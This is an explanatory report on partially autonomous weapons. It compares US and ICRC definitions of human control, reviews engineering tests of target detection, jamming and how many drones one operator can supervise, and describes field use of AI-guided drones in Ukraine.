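# Human control over partially autonomous weapons and public acceptance of them

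## What partial autonomy is and how human control is described

An autonomous weapon can carry out some or all of an attack without a person directing it. Most weapons that armies, manufacturers and newspapers call autonomous are only partially autonomous, meaning that they perform some steps of an attack themselves and people perform or approve the others. For example, a drone may fly itself to an area, recognise a truck on camera or steer itself into a target, while people choose the mission, judge whether the truck is hostile and give permission to strike. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human decision once someone has activated it.

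Governments, lawyers and companies draw the line between the two in different places. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the American rules, criticizes people for routinely treating half a dozen terms as interchangeable. Some of the terms describe what a machine can do, and others describe what a military allows it to do.

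### The engagement cycle

An attack has six steps: searching an area, detecting an object, identifying what it is and whose it is, deciding whether to attack it, striking, and assessing the result. This sequence is the engagement cycle, which soldiers often call the "kill chain". A machine can perform one step while people perform the rest, so "autonomous" describes individual steps, and only loosely the weapon as a whole.

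A single scale from "less" to "more" autonomous loses information, as two older weapons show. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon into four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and sometimes navigates too, but a person has picked its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but it does not move or navigate on its own, and a person has to fire it. Neither weapon is plainly more autonomous than the other. Autonomy within each function also depends on how often the machine needs an operator and how well it copes with uncertain surroundings.

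"Autonomous" and "unmanned" also mean different things, though Ukrainian sources often use them interchangeably, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the study. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The attack was unmanned but hardly autonomous, because people steered the machines by remote control.

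### In, on and out of the loop

The most common shorthand for human control describes a person's role in the decision to strike. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop individual strikes.

These positions often depend on how an army chooses to operate a weapon. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can execute the whole mission while the operator supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator must still make the final decision. In practice, then, the human was in the loop, which an outsider could not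 have learned from the drone's specifications alone.

Disputes about past attacks have the same cause. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had acted fully autonomously. Its maker, STM, rejects that conclusion and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

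Another limit of the loop terms is that they describe only the decision and the strike, not the steps before them. An operator who approves every strike is in the loop even if software found and identified all the targets and its output is her only information. How much control her approval gives her then depends on whether she can check that output.

### The American and the Red Cross definitions

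Two definitions dominate the debate, one from the US military and the other from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, has three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".
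- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human", but it defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, so the meaning changed little. A larger revision may follow, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The definitions given here are from the 2023 version.

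The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", supervised ones to "on the loop" and the remaining autonomous ones to "out of the loop". The match is rough. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way after a person aims and releases them. It also includes any weapon with terminal guidance, meaning software that steers it through the last stretch to a target, as long as an operator chose that target. A person approves the attack in both cases, but the category does not specify whether anyone can call it off afterwards.

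The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Under this definition, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when information from its sensors matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not contain artificial intelligence. A mine, for example, meets the definition because the weight of whatever passes over it sets it off.

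So the American test depends on who chose the target, and the ICRC's on what triggers the force. The two tests classify many weapons the same way, but not all.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|
| Missile locked on to a chosen target before launch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Homing munition that locks on after launch | Semi-autonomous, if tactics make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view | Arguably autonomous |
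| Supervised gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone that hunts for enemy radars by itself | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous |
| Software that proposes targets to a commander | Outside, unless it counts as a weapon | Outside |

The definitions disagree most clearly about mines, which the directive excludes by name. They may also disagree about munitions that lock on after launch. The operator has a particular target in mind, and the American definition relies on tactics and procedure to ensure that nothing else is in view when the seeker switches on. But the seeker responds to whatever it then detects. The ICRC excludes "locking on" to pre-defined targets from its definition, and it is debatable whether a target that the munition has not yet detected counts as pre-defined.

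The term "specific target group" is also vague. The directive gives as examples a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla of ships, and it excludes a general class, such as every tank of a given model. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. If the drones then hit an unlawful target, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

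The last row of the table, and perhaps the most contested, is decision support, software that proposes targets or options but does not itself fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, argues that lethal decisions increasingly happen in the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets. It proposes that a definition of autonomous weapons cover not only the drone but any software able to select and engage targets without an operator. This would still leave out software that only advises, however much the operator relies on it.

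### Control before launch

People can control a weapon by approving or stopping a strike, or by limiting beforehand what the weapon can attack, where, and for how long. A ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot against incoming missiles, but they can restrict the ship's gun to fast objects approaching through the air and switch it on only when they expect an attack.

Existing practice relies heavily on such limits. The ICRC found that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in position, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception, because armies have used them with far fewer restrictions, and the consequences for civilians were so grave that states wrote separate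 treaties about them. The American directive also calls for weapons to finish an attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions or, if they cannot, to break off or ask an operator for more input.

Limits of this kind depend on a forecast. A commander who releases a weapon over a road for an hour is predicting what will be on it, and the prediction becomes less reliable as the time and area increase. The ICRC's (2026) central objection to autonomous weapons is that the user cannot determine the target in advance, because sensors and general profiles trigger the strike. Narrow limits reduce this problem but do not remove it. A joint 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute therefore called for a combination of controls, including restrictions on the type of target. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which summarises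 that report, adds that human input at earlier phases cannot substitute for control when the weapon is in use, and that militaries may need to run such weapons at human speed to make that control possible.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish between direct and indirect control. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control, or control by design, rests on trust in how the machine will perform, which its makers try to earn through testing and engineering. Most weapons combine the two, and a weapon with little direct control needs a great deal of indirect control.

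### Meaningful human control and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Many states want a general standard that would apply to any machine. They discuss autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the leading candidate for this standard is meaningful human control. It requires that a person understand an attack, be able to influence it, and answer for it. Forty-two states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army.

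The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A 2018 American white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

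American diplomats have given a reason for avoiding the word "control". In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, they describe an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little judgment, "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system". The worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, is real. But it is a weak argument against meaningful human control, since the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such an operator.

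A weapon that nobody can stop after launch may meet one standard but not the other. A commander who understood the weapon, chose where and when to use it, and accepted the risk may well have exercised appropriate judgment, but it is much less clear that she kept meaningful control, because she could no longer influence what the weapon did. Critics of the American phrase can fairly object that "appropriate" sets no minimum, though its defenders can reply that "meaningful" does not set a precise one either. Some governments use language from both standards. British defence doctrine, for example, refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement".

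### A worked example: a drone with terminal guidance

Pilots fly a type of small attack drone common in Ukraine using the view from its camera. CSIS reports that a typical strike involves three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. For example, the pilot might mark a truck on the screen and software would then fly the drone the last few hundred metres. This is well within the technology's range, since CSIS reports that recognition software locks on to targets at about one kilometre on average in combat, and at up to two in good conditions.

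| Step | Who acts | Who could still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The pilot flies along a road and watches the camera feed | The pilot or the commander |
| Detect | The pilot notices a vehicle, or software outlines it on the screen | The pilot or the commander |
| Identify | The pilot and commander judge that it is an enemy truck; software may suggest a type | The pilot or the commander |
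| Decide | The commander approves the attack and the pilot marks the truck | The commander, or the pilot by not marking it |
| Strike | Software keeps the truck in view and steers the drone into it | The pilot, if the design allows an override and the radio link holds; otherwise nobody |
| Assess | The crew looks at the result, often through another drone | Nobody can undo the strike; the crew can decide against a second one |

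Because a person chose the truck, this drone has a human in the loop. It is semi-autonomous under the American directive and falls outside the ICRC's definition. But if jamming cuts the radio link after the pilot has marked the target, no one can intervene in the last seconds. An artillery shell cannot be recalled in flight either, but it does not track a target. If the truck disappears behind a house and a bus comes out on the other side, the drone's software may mistake the bus for the truck, and no one can correct it.

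If the crew instead gives the drone pictures of that model of truck and sends it to search the road alone, it counts as autonomous under both definitions, because nobody has selected an individual target or a specific group. The airframe, the camera and perhaps most of the software are the same as before.

### Reassurance or alarm

Partial autonomy could make weapons more acceptable to the public by reassuring people that a person still decides. It could also alarm people, because a machine that needs so much human help may seem too unreliable to trust with a weapon.

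The value of the human decision is open to argument. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, and he authorised fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between reports might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the lethal decision because, in his view, computers calculate and do not judge. Another reader could take the same story as a case for handing more of the decision to machines.

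If reassurance is the stronger reaction, support should rise with each additional step that humans control. If alarm is stronger, people should care more about how often the machine errs than about who approves the strike, and a report that software mistook a bus for a truck should reduce support even if a person ordered the strike.

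## Engineering evidence: why the weapons still need people

In 2025 and 2026, several engineering teams published measurements of how often software makes errors such as mistaking a bus for a truck. They mostly tested one ability at a time, such as spotting a vehicle or judging whether a building is destroyed, on recorded images or in simulators. These tests isolate the causes of failure better than combat reports do, but they leave out the smoke, haste and damaged equipment of a real attack.

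### Spotting a vehicle from the air

A detector is a program that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels it. Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises when the program finds more of the objects and falls when it raises false alarms. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one closely enough. A detector that scores 30% may find many more than 30% of the vehicles, because false alarms also lower the score.

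*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 video frames of tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The best detector scored just under 30%. On small objects seen from the air (those covering less than about 32 by 32 pixels), no detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

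These scores understate what an army could achieve, because nobody had trained the detectors on military images. The team wanted to know whether training on civilian images would be enough, and concluded that it was not. Some of the errors were also harmless, such as a box that enclosed a tank but left out the end of its gun barrel. But training a detector further on one kind of image can make it worse on another. When the team trained its best detector on civilian drone footage, the score on aerial images rose from 18.7% to 25.8%, but the score on images taken from the ground fell from 29.7% to 21.9%.

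In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though Ukrainian developers had trained the software on military footage of Russian tanks. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, told the same outlet that its software identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure seems to be the confidence that the program displays beside each vehicle rather than the share of vehicles it identifies correctly.

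Sources also disagree about range. CSIS gives an average lock-on distance of about one kilometre, but a Ukrainian manufacturer cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that the cameras on small front-line drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Differences between cameras probably explain part of the gap. Detection becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels wide, and good sensors, especially thermal ones, are expensive.

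### Unfamiliar conditions, camouflage and decoys

Detectors learn from examples and do worse on scenes unlike those examples, a problem engineers call domain shift. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* by training a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. The detector scored 86.6% on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8% on camouflaged ones. Branches and nets lowered the score most, because they break up a vehicle's outline.

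Most of these vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A distant drone would also have to find the vehicle.

Better training recovered part of the loss. When the team used an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9%. Laying black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 62.6%, so much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles, and realistic camouflage added the rest.

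Decoys are a different problem because the software has to reject objects built to look like real targets. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, photographed camouflaged metal and plastic tanks, metal and plastic missile vehicles, and jeeps from a drone. They used a heat-sensitive camera, one that separates light into 25 narrow bands, and one that registers how surfaces polarise light. Detectors using a single camera found 52% to 62% of the targets. Combining all three cameras raised this to 70%, and about 90% of the combined system's detections were correct.

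The infrared camera missed a metal tank, because metal gives off relatively little heat radiation, and the multi-band camera led to false detections of plastic tanks in woodland. These different failures are a good reason to carry several sensors, but three targets in ten still went undetected. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the result does not show how well the system would work in a new landscape.

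CSIS reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also lists camouflaged targets among the problems slowing deployment. Both statements could be true, since a heat camera can reveal some vehicles that a pilot would miss and fail to show others that a pilot would notice. Ordinary terrain can also cause errors. A Ukrainian drone commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said the software had mistaken shiny puddles for vehicles.

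### The computer on the drone

A drone that may lose its radio link has to carry its own computer. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for aerial images that processes 24 frames a second on a small Nvidia board and 65 on a larger one. Two other detectors ran faster on the small board, at 37 and 42 frames a second, but scored 2.9 and 4.4 points lower.

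The choice of detection model affects performance as much as the choice of computer board. In *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026), detectors running on the same computer with a 10-watt power limit processed between 11.5 and 43.7 frames a second. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 0.6 metres between frames with the fastest detector and 2.4 metres with the slowest. The slowest detector also used nearly four times as much energy per frame as the fastest.

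A bigger computer would help, but its weight and power use mean that the drone must carry fewer explosives or sensors, or fly less far. It also adds to the price of a drone that will probably not come back. The head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, estimated that a simple targeting system costs about $150 per drone. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies therefore tend to train small models on small sets of images, so that the models run on cheap chips and are quick to update. But smaller models were generally less accurate than larger ones in the European tests by Liezenga and colleagues.

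### Friend, foe or bystander

Even a detector that found every tank would not identify which side each one belonged to. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72, and both armies drive civilian cars and vans. Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class because their training data contained no military ones. They noted that a human operator would then have to assess the threat from anything the software found.

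Armies work around the problem partly by adding markings. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert observed six Russian drones flying as a group in May 2025, with wings of different colours so that they could recognise each other. Such markings only help an army's systems recognise its own equipment, and an enemy can copy them.

Operators also identify targets by knowing where friendly units are. Ukrainian drone crews use an application in Delta, the army's battlefield information system, to plan missions and avoid friendly fire. A better camera does not supply this information, and a drone that has lost its link cannot receive updates. The head of a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone crews told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best against fixed targets 40 to 120 kilometres away, such as radars and jamming stations. Forces generally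 avoid using it at the front line, where their own troops are close by.

### Why a low error rate can produce many wrong targets

Detection tests usually use images chosen because they contain targets. On a real road, most objects are not targets, so a detection is more likely to be a false alarm. The following example uses hypothetical figures.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, 20 of them military. The software detects 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 18 military objects and about 20 of the other 980, so only 48% of its flags are right.

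Now suppose that a person checks every flag. She removes 80% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones.

| Illustrative case | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 18 | about 20 | 48% |
| Software and a checker | about 16 | about 4 | about 81% |

The checker makes a large difference, although about four wrong targets remain and missed military objects rise from two to about four. Her value depends on how well she checks. If she removed only 30% of the false flags, about 54% of the remaining flags would be correct, which is hardly better than the software alone. This could easily happen if she saw only the same blurred image as the software. Laboratory experiments can measure how well people check in practice.

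The result also depends on how rare the targets are. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were military, the same software would be right 92% of the time without any checker. A detector that performs well against a column of tanks may therefore perform badly on a road full of commuters.

Better software could eventually do the checker's work. If it wrongly flagged 0.4% of non-military objects instead of 2%, about 82% of its flags would be right without her review, and it would keep the true targets that she rejects by mistake. The arithmetic supports human checking at present error rates, but it does not show that a person will always be necessary.

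### Judging the result of a strike

Battle damage assessment, the last step of the engagement cycle, is difficult for a one-way attack drone because the explosion destroys its camera.

Public tests of software that assesses damage to buildings mostly concern natural disasters. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, in which teams wrote software that compared a satellite photograph taken before a disaster with a radar image taken afterwards. The software had to outline each building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. The leading team scored 0.513 out of 1 on buildings from disasters that also appeared in the training data. The same team scored 0.069 on a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica, neither of which was in the training data, and the winner of that round scored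 0.182.

The comparison with a drone strike is loose, since a burning truck seen from 200 metres up is easier to assess than a roof seen by satellite radar. But the size of the fall in performance matters because each new strike is also a new event. A program that wrongly reports a target as intact may cause a second attack on a wreck and the people around it, while wrongly reporting it as destroyed leaves the threat in place.

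### Jamming increases the demand for autonomy and removes supervision

The radio link to a drone carries video to the operator and commands back. Jamming disrupts one or both with noise, and a pilot who can no longer see or steer will usually lose the drone or miss the target. This is the main military reason for automating the last part of the flight. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are rough because they come from a study based on interviews and count a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success, but even half that improvement would be worthwhile.

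Jamming the drone's link leaves the operator unable to watch the drone or call it off. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. With a working link, an operator might at least have noticed the change of target.

Designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do when its link to the operator fails. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, it does so unsupervised. The American directive's alternative is to ask an operator for more input, which the drone cannot do without the link.

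How much control the operator keeps depends on where the jammer is. If it is near the target, she can approve the attack before the drone enters the jammed area, and she loses only the chance to stop it. But a Ukrainian manufacturer reported in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line, so drones were losing contact soon after launch. The operator may then have no target to mark, and terminal guidance does not help. Only a drone that finds and chooses its own target would work, which requires much more autonomy than terminal guidance.

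Another solution to jamming is to protect the link between pilot and drone. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot can see and steer all the way to the target. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies turned to these drones when machine vision proved disappointing. A former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had been far more effective than AI-based targeting. Autonomy is therefore only one way to reach a target despite jamming. However, the cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, and each pilot can still fly only one drone at a time.

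### How many drones one person can manage

Armies short of soldiers hope that one operator will eventually supervise many drones. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced two quantities that help to estimate how many. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can manage. Researchers combine neglect time with interaction time, meaning how long the person needs to deal with a robot once it requires attention:

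Number of drones = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention (its interaction time), one operator can handle 80 / 20, or 4, drones. While one drone flies alone, the operator can attend to the three others. If automation extends the neglect time to 120 seconds and cuts the interaction time to 5 seconds, the operator can handle 125 / 5, or 25, drones.

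The formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another. In attacks they rarely do, and a swarm is often sent so that its drones arrive together. If 25 drones reach the same tree line at once and each needs approval for a strike, then at five seconds per decision the last one waits two minutes. In that time, at 60 kilometres an hour, it will have flown another two kilometres or circled over people who are trying to shoot it down.

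Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time, so the number becomes neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1. If each request waits 20 seconds, for example, the first answer falls from 4 to 2.5 and the second from 25 to about 6. The more automated system loses more because its high capacity depended on very short interactions.

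Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulator in which an operator supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The largest cause was operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed them, which reduced capacity more than the queue itself did. Such lapses reduced capacity by 36% even in a highly automated version where operators had to step in only for exceptions.

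Newer work supports the suspicion that the simple formula is too generous. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common models overestimated how many robots people managed, and that actual numbers fell further below the limit as the operator's estimate diverged from the robot's ability. By contrast, simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* produced maximum teams at least as large as the formula predicts. The maximum depends on how much the timings vary and on the order in which the operator serves the robots. Good scheduling can therefore shorten a queue, but it does not help an operator who misjudges which robots need attention.

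In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied exercises run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at US Army urban training sites. One commander directed a swarm of 100 ground and air vehicles and completed the missions. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, Adams told Mobility Engineering in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The design target was one operator for up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023).

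According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, commanders selected a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, much as a quarterback does. They did not drive the vehicles or attend to each in turn. The trial therefore shows that one person can direct 100 robots, but not that one person can examine 100 proposed targets, because each target takes time to examine however well the robots fly.

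Sudden changes in a swarm's size make it harder even to watch. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it, and some participants described stress or panic. These were online volunteers doing a task that software could largely take over, so the figures do not apply directly to soldiers. Still, a battlefield swarm could grow or shrink just as abruptly when drones join the mission or enemy fire destroys some of the swarm.

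### Which limits better models can remove

Some of these limits are already easing. More military images, extra sensors and faster chips reduce recognition errors, and the Ukrainian officer who complained about missed tanks called the improvement "just a matter of time". Lancelot's founder expects the next version of his company's software to match the best drone pilots. If he is right, the weapons will need less human help to spot vehicles.

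The enemy will also adapt. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian air bases in June 2025, Russia put different paint and tyres on its aircraft to confuse image-matching software, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press. Russia could likewise program its drones to swerve when an interceptor approaches. Each trick may work only until developers retrain the software, but people have to notice the failure, collect new images and send out an update. Better models can shift this work from pilots to the people who maintain the software, but people still have to do it.

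Other limits would remain even with a perfect detector. A picture of a truck does not show who owns it or whether its driver has just surrendered. An operator still needs time to consider each strike, however quickly the software proposes strikes. Drones could fill some of these gaps by sharing information, such as the positions of friendly troops, or by watching each other's strikes, but the enemy can jam the links between them too.

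## Field evidence: what people still do in weapons now in use

Most of the field evidence on partially autonomous weapons comes from the war in Ukraine. Both armies are experimenting with software that takes over more of the attack, but until mid-2026 they used machine vision widely only for terminal guidance, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The accounts come from pilots, manufacturers, ministries and investigators, nearly all of whom have a stake in how people see the weapons.

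### What the pilot does

CSIS describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, which drone manufacturers called one of the most widely used targeting systems. Before each mission, the pilot enters a PIN code that prevents anyone who captures the drone from using its targeting function. She flies the drone by hand towards the target area, watching a video feed with an enlarged picture in one corner. The screen also shows the strength of the radio signal relative to the surrounding noise. If jamming blocks the signal, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. The software flies the drone from then on, but if the link still works, she can make small corrections, for example towards a tank's thinnest armour.

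The cruise control partly solves the problem of jammers along the front line, since a drone can keep flying through a jammed strip and regain its signal on the far side. It does not help if the jamming extends all the way to the target.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar module for $50 to $100. As with the VGI-9, the pilot does all the searching and identifying herself. She then flips a switch, a red square encloses the truck on her screen, and one algorithm tracks it while another handles the flying.

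Some products take over part of that work. ZIR, a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap, detects targets automatically and locks on from a kilometre away. Its maker trained it to recognise tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans. One enthusiast quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) said that at that distance the AI marks a target the operator may not even see. This is a military advantage, but it weakens the operator's check on the target.

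### How often the drones hit

CSIS reports that autonomous software raises success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, but the gain depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. For those pilots, the software would improve results by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.7, not the "three to four" that CSIS gives overall. Much of its value therefore lies in making ordinary pilots good enough, and CSIS found that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

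CSIS also reports that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same evidence in another form, since a crew needs about eight drones per hit on average at a success rate of 12%, and 1.3 at 75%.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a more formal test, held in September 2026, of guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot did not touch the controls. To pass, a company had to hit the vehicle twice within three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

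The pass mark is less informative than it seems. A drone that hits with probability *p* on each attempt can pass by hitting on the first two attempts, with probability *p*², or by missing one of them and hitting on the third, with probability 2*p*²(1 − *p*). Its total probability of passing is therefore *p*²(3 − 2*p*).

| Chance of a hit on each attempt | Chance that one company passes | Chance that at least six of seven pass |
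|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 75% | 84% | 70% |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that all seven products are equally good. The result fits the 70–80% from CSIS well, but it would not be very surprising if the true success rate were 60%. The ministry's description does not mention jamming, decoys or camouflage, and nobody in the trial had to decide whether the vehicle was hostile.

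### From the trenches to the supply roads

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about one in 200 of that year's nearly two million drones. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew ordinary first-person-view drones in eastern Ukraine from late 2024 to early 2025. In Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), he says he arrived excited and left "a bit disillusioned", partly because jamming so easily cut the link between pilot and drone.

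Drones with autonomous features came into daily combat use during 2025, according to a New York Times Magazine report archived by the AI Incident Database. One was the Bumblebee, made by Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. The report cites the manufacturer's pamphlet for a figure of more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring, and pilots said they had flown thousands more since. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that in March 2026 soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee picks out a target, locks on and flies into it, and can work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean either that nobody steers the last stretch or that nobody chooses the target.

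By July 2026 the technology had spread to fixed-wing drones that attack trucks on Russian supply roads well behind the front. The makers of these mid-range drones describe them as partially autonomous, according to 24 Канал's *Это вопрос времени* (2026). The head of the arms company Trident Group told the outlet that full autonomy was inevitable.

The Ministry of Defence says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, and that its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to hit targets. But it gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 300 strikes a month to 3,000, or from 3,000 to 30,000. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, so even 30,000 strikes a month would be a minority of attacks.

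The division of work between person and machine has changed less than the scale of use. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) found that software speeds up analysis and steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight, while people keep control over lethal decisions. The ministry said the same in September. But the time during which the drone may be beyond recall has grown. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour reaches its target in 18 seconds if it locks on from 500 metres, and in 72 seconds if it locks on from two kilometres, which is long enough for a truck to reach a crossroads full of other traffic.

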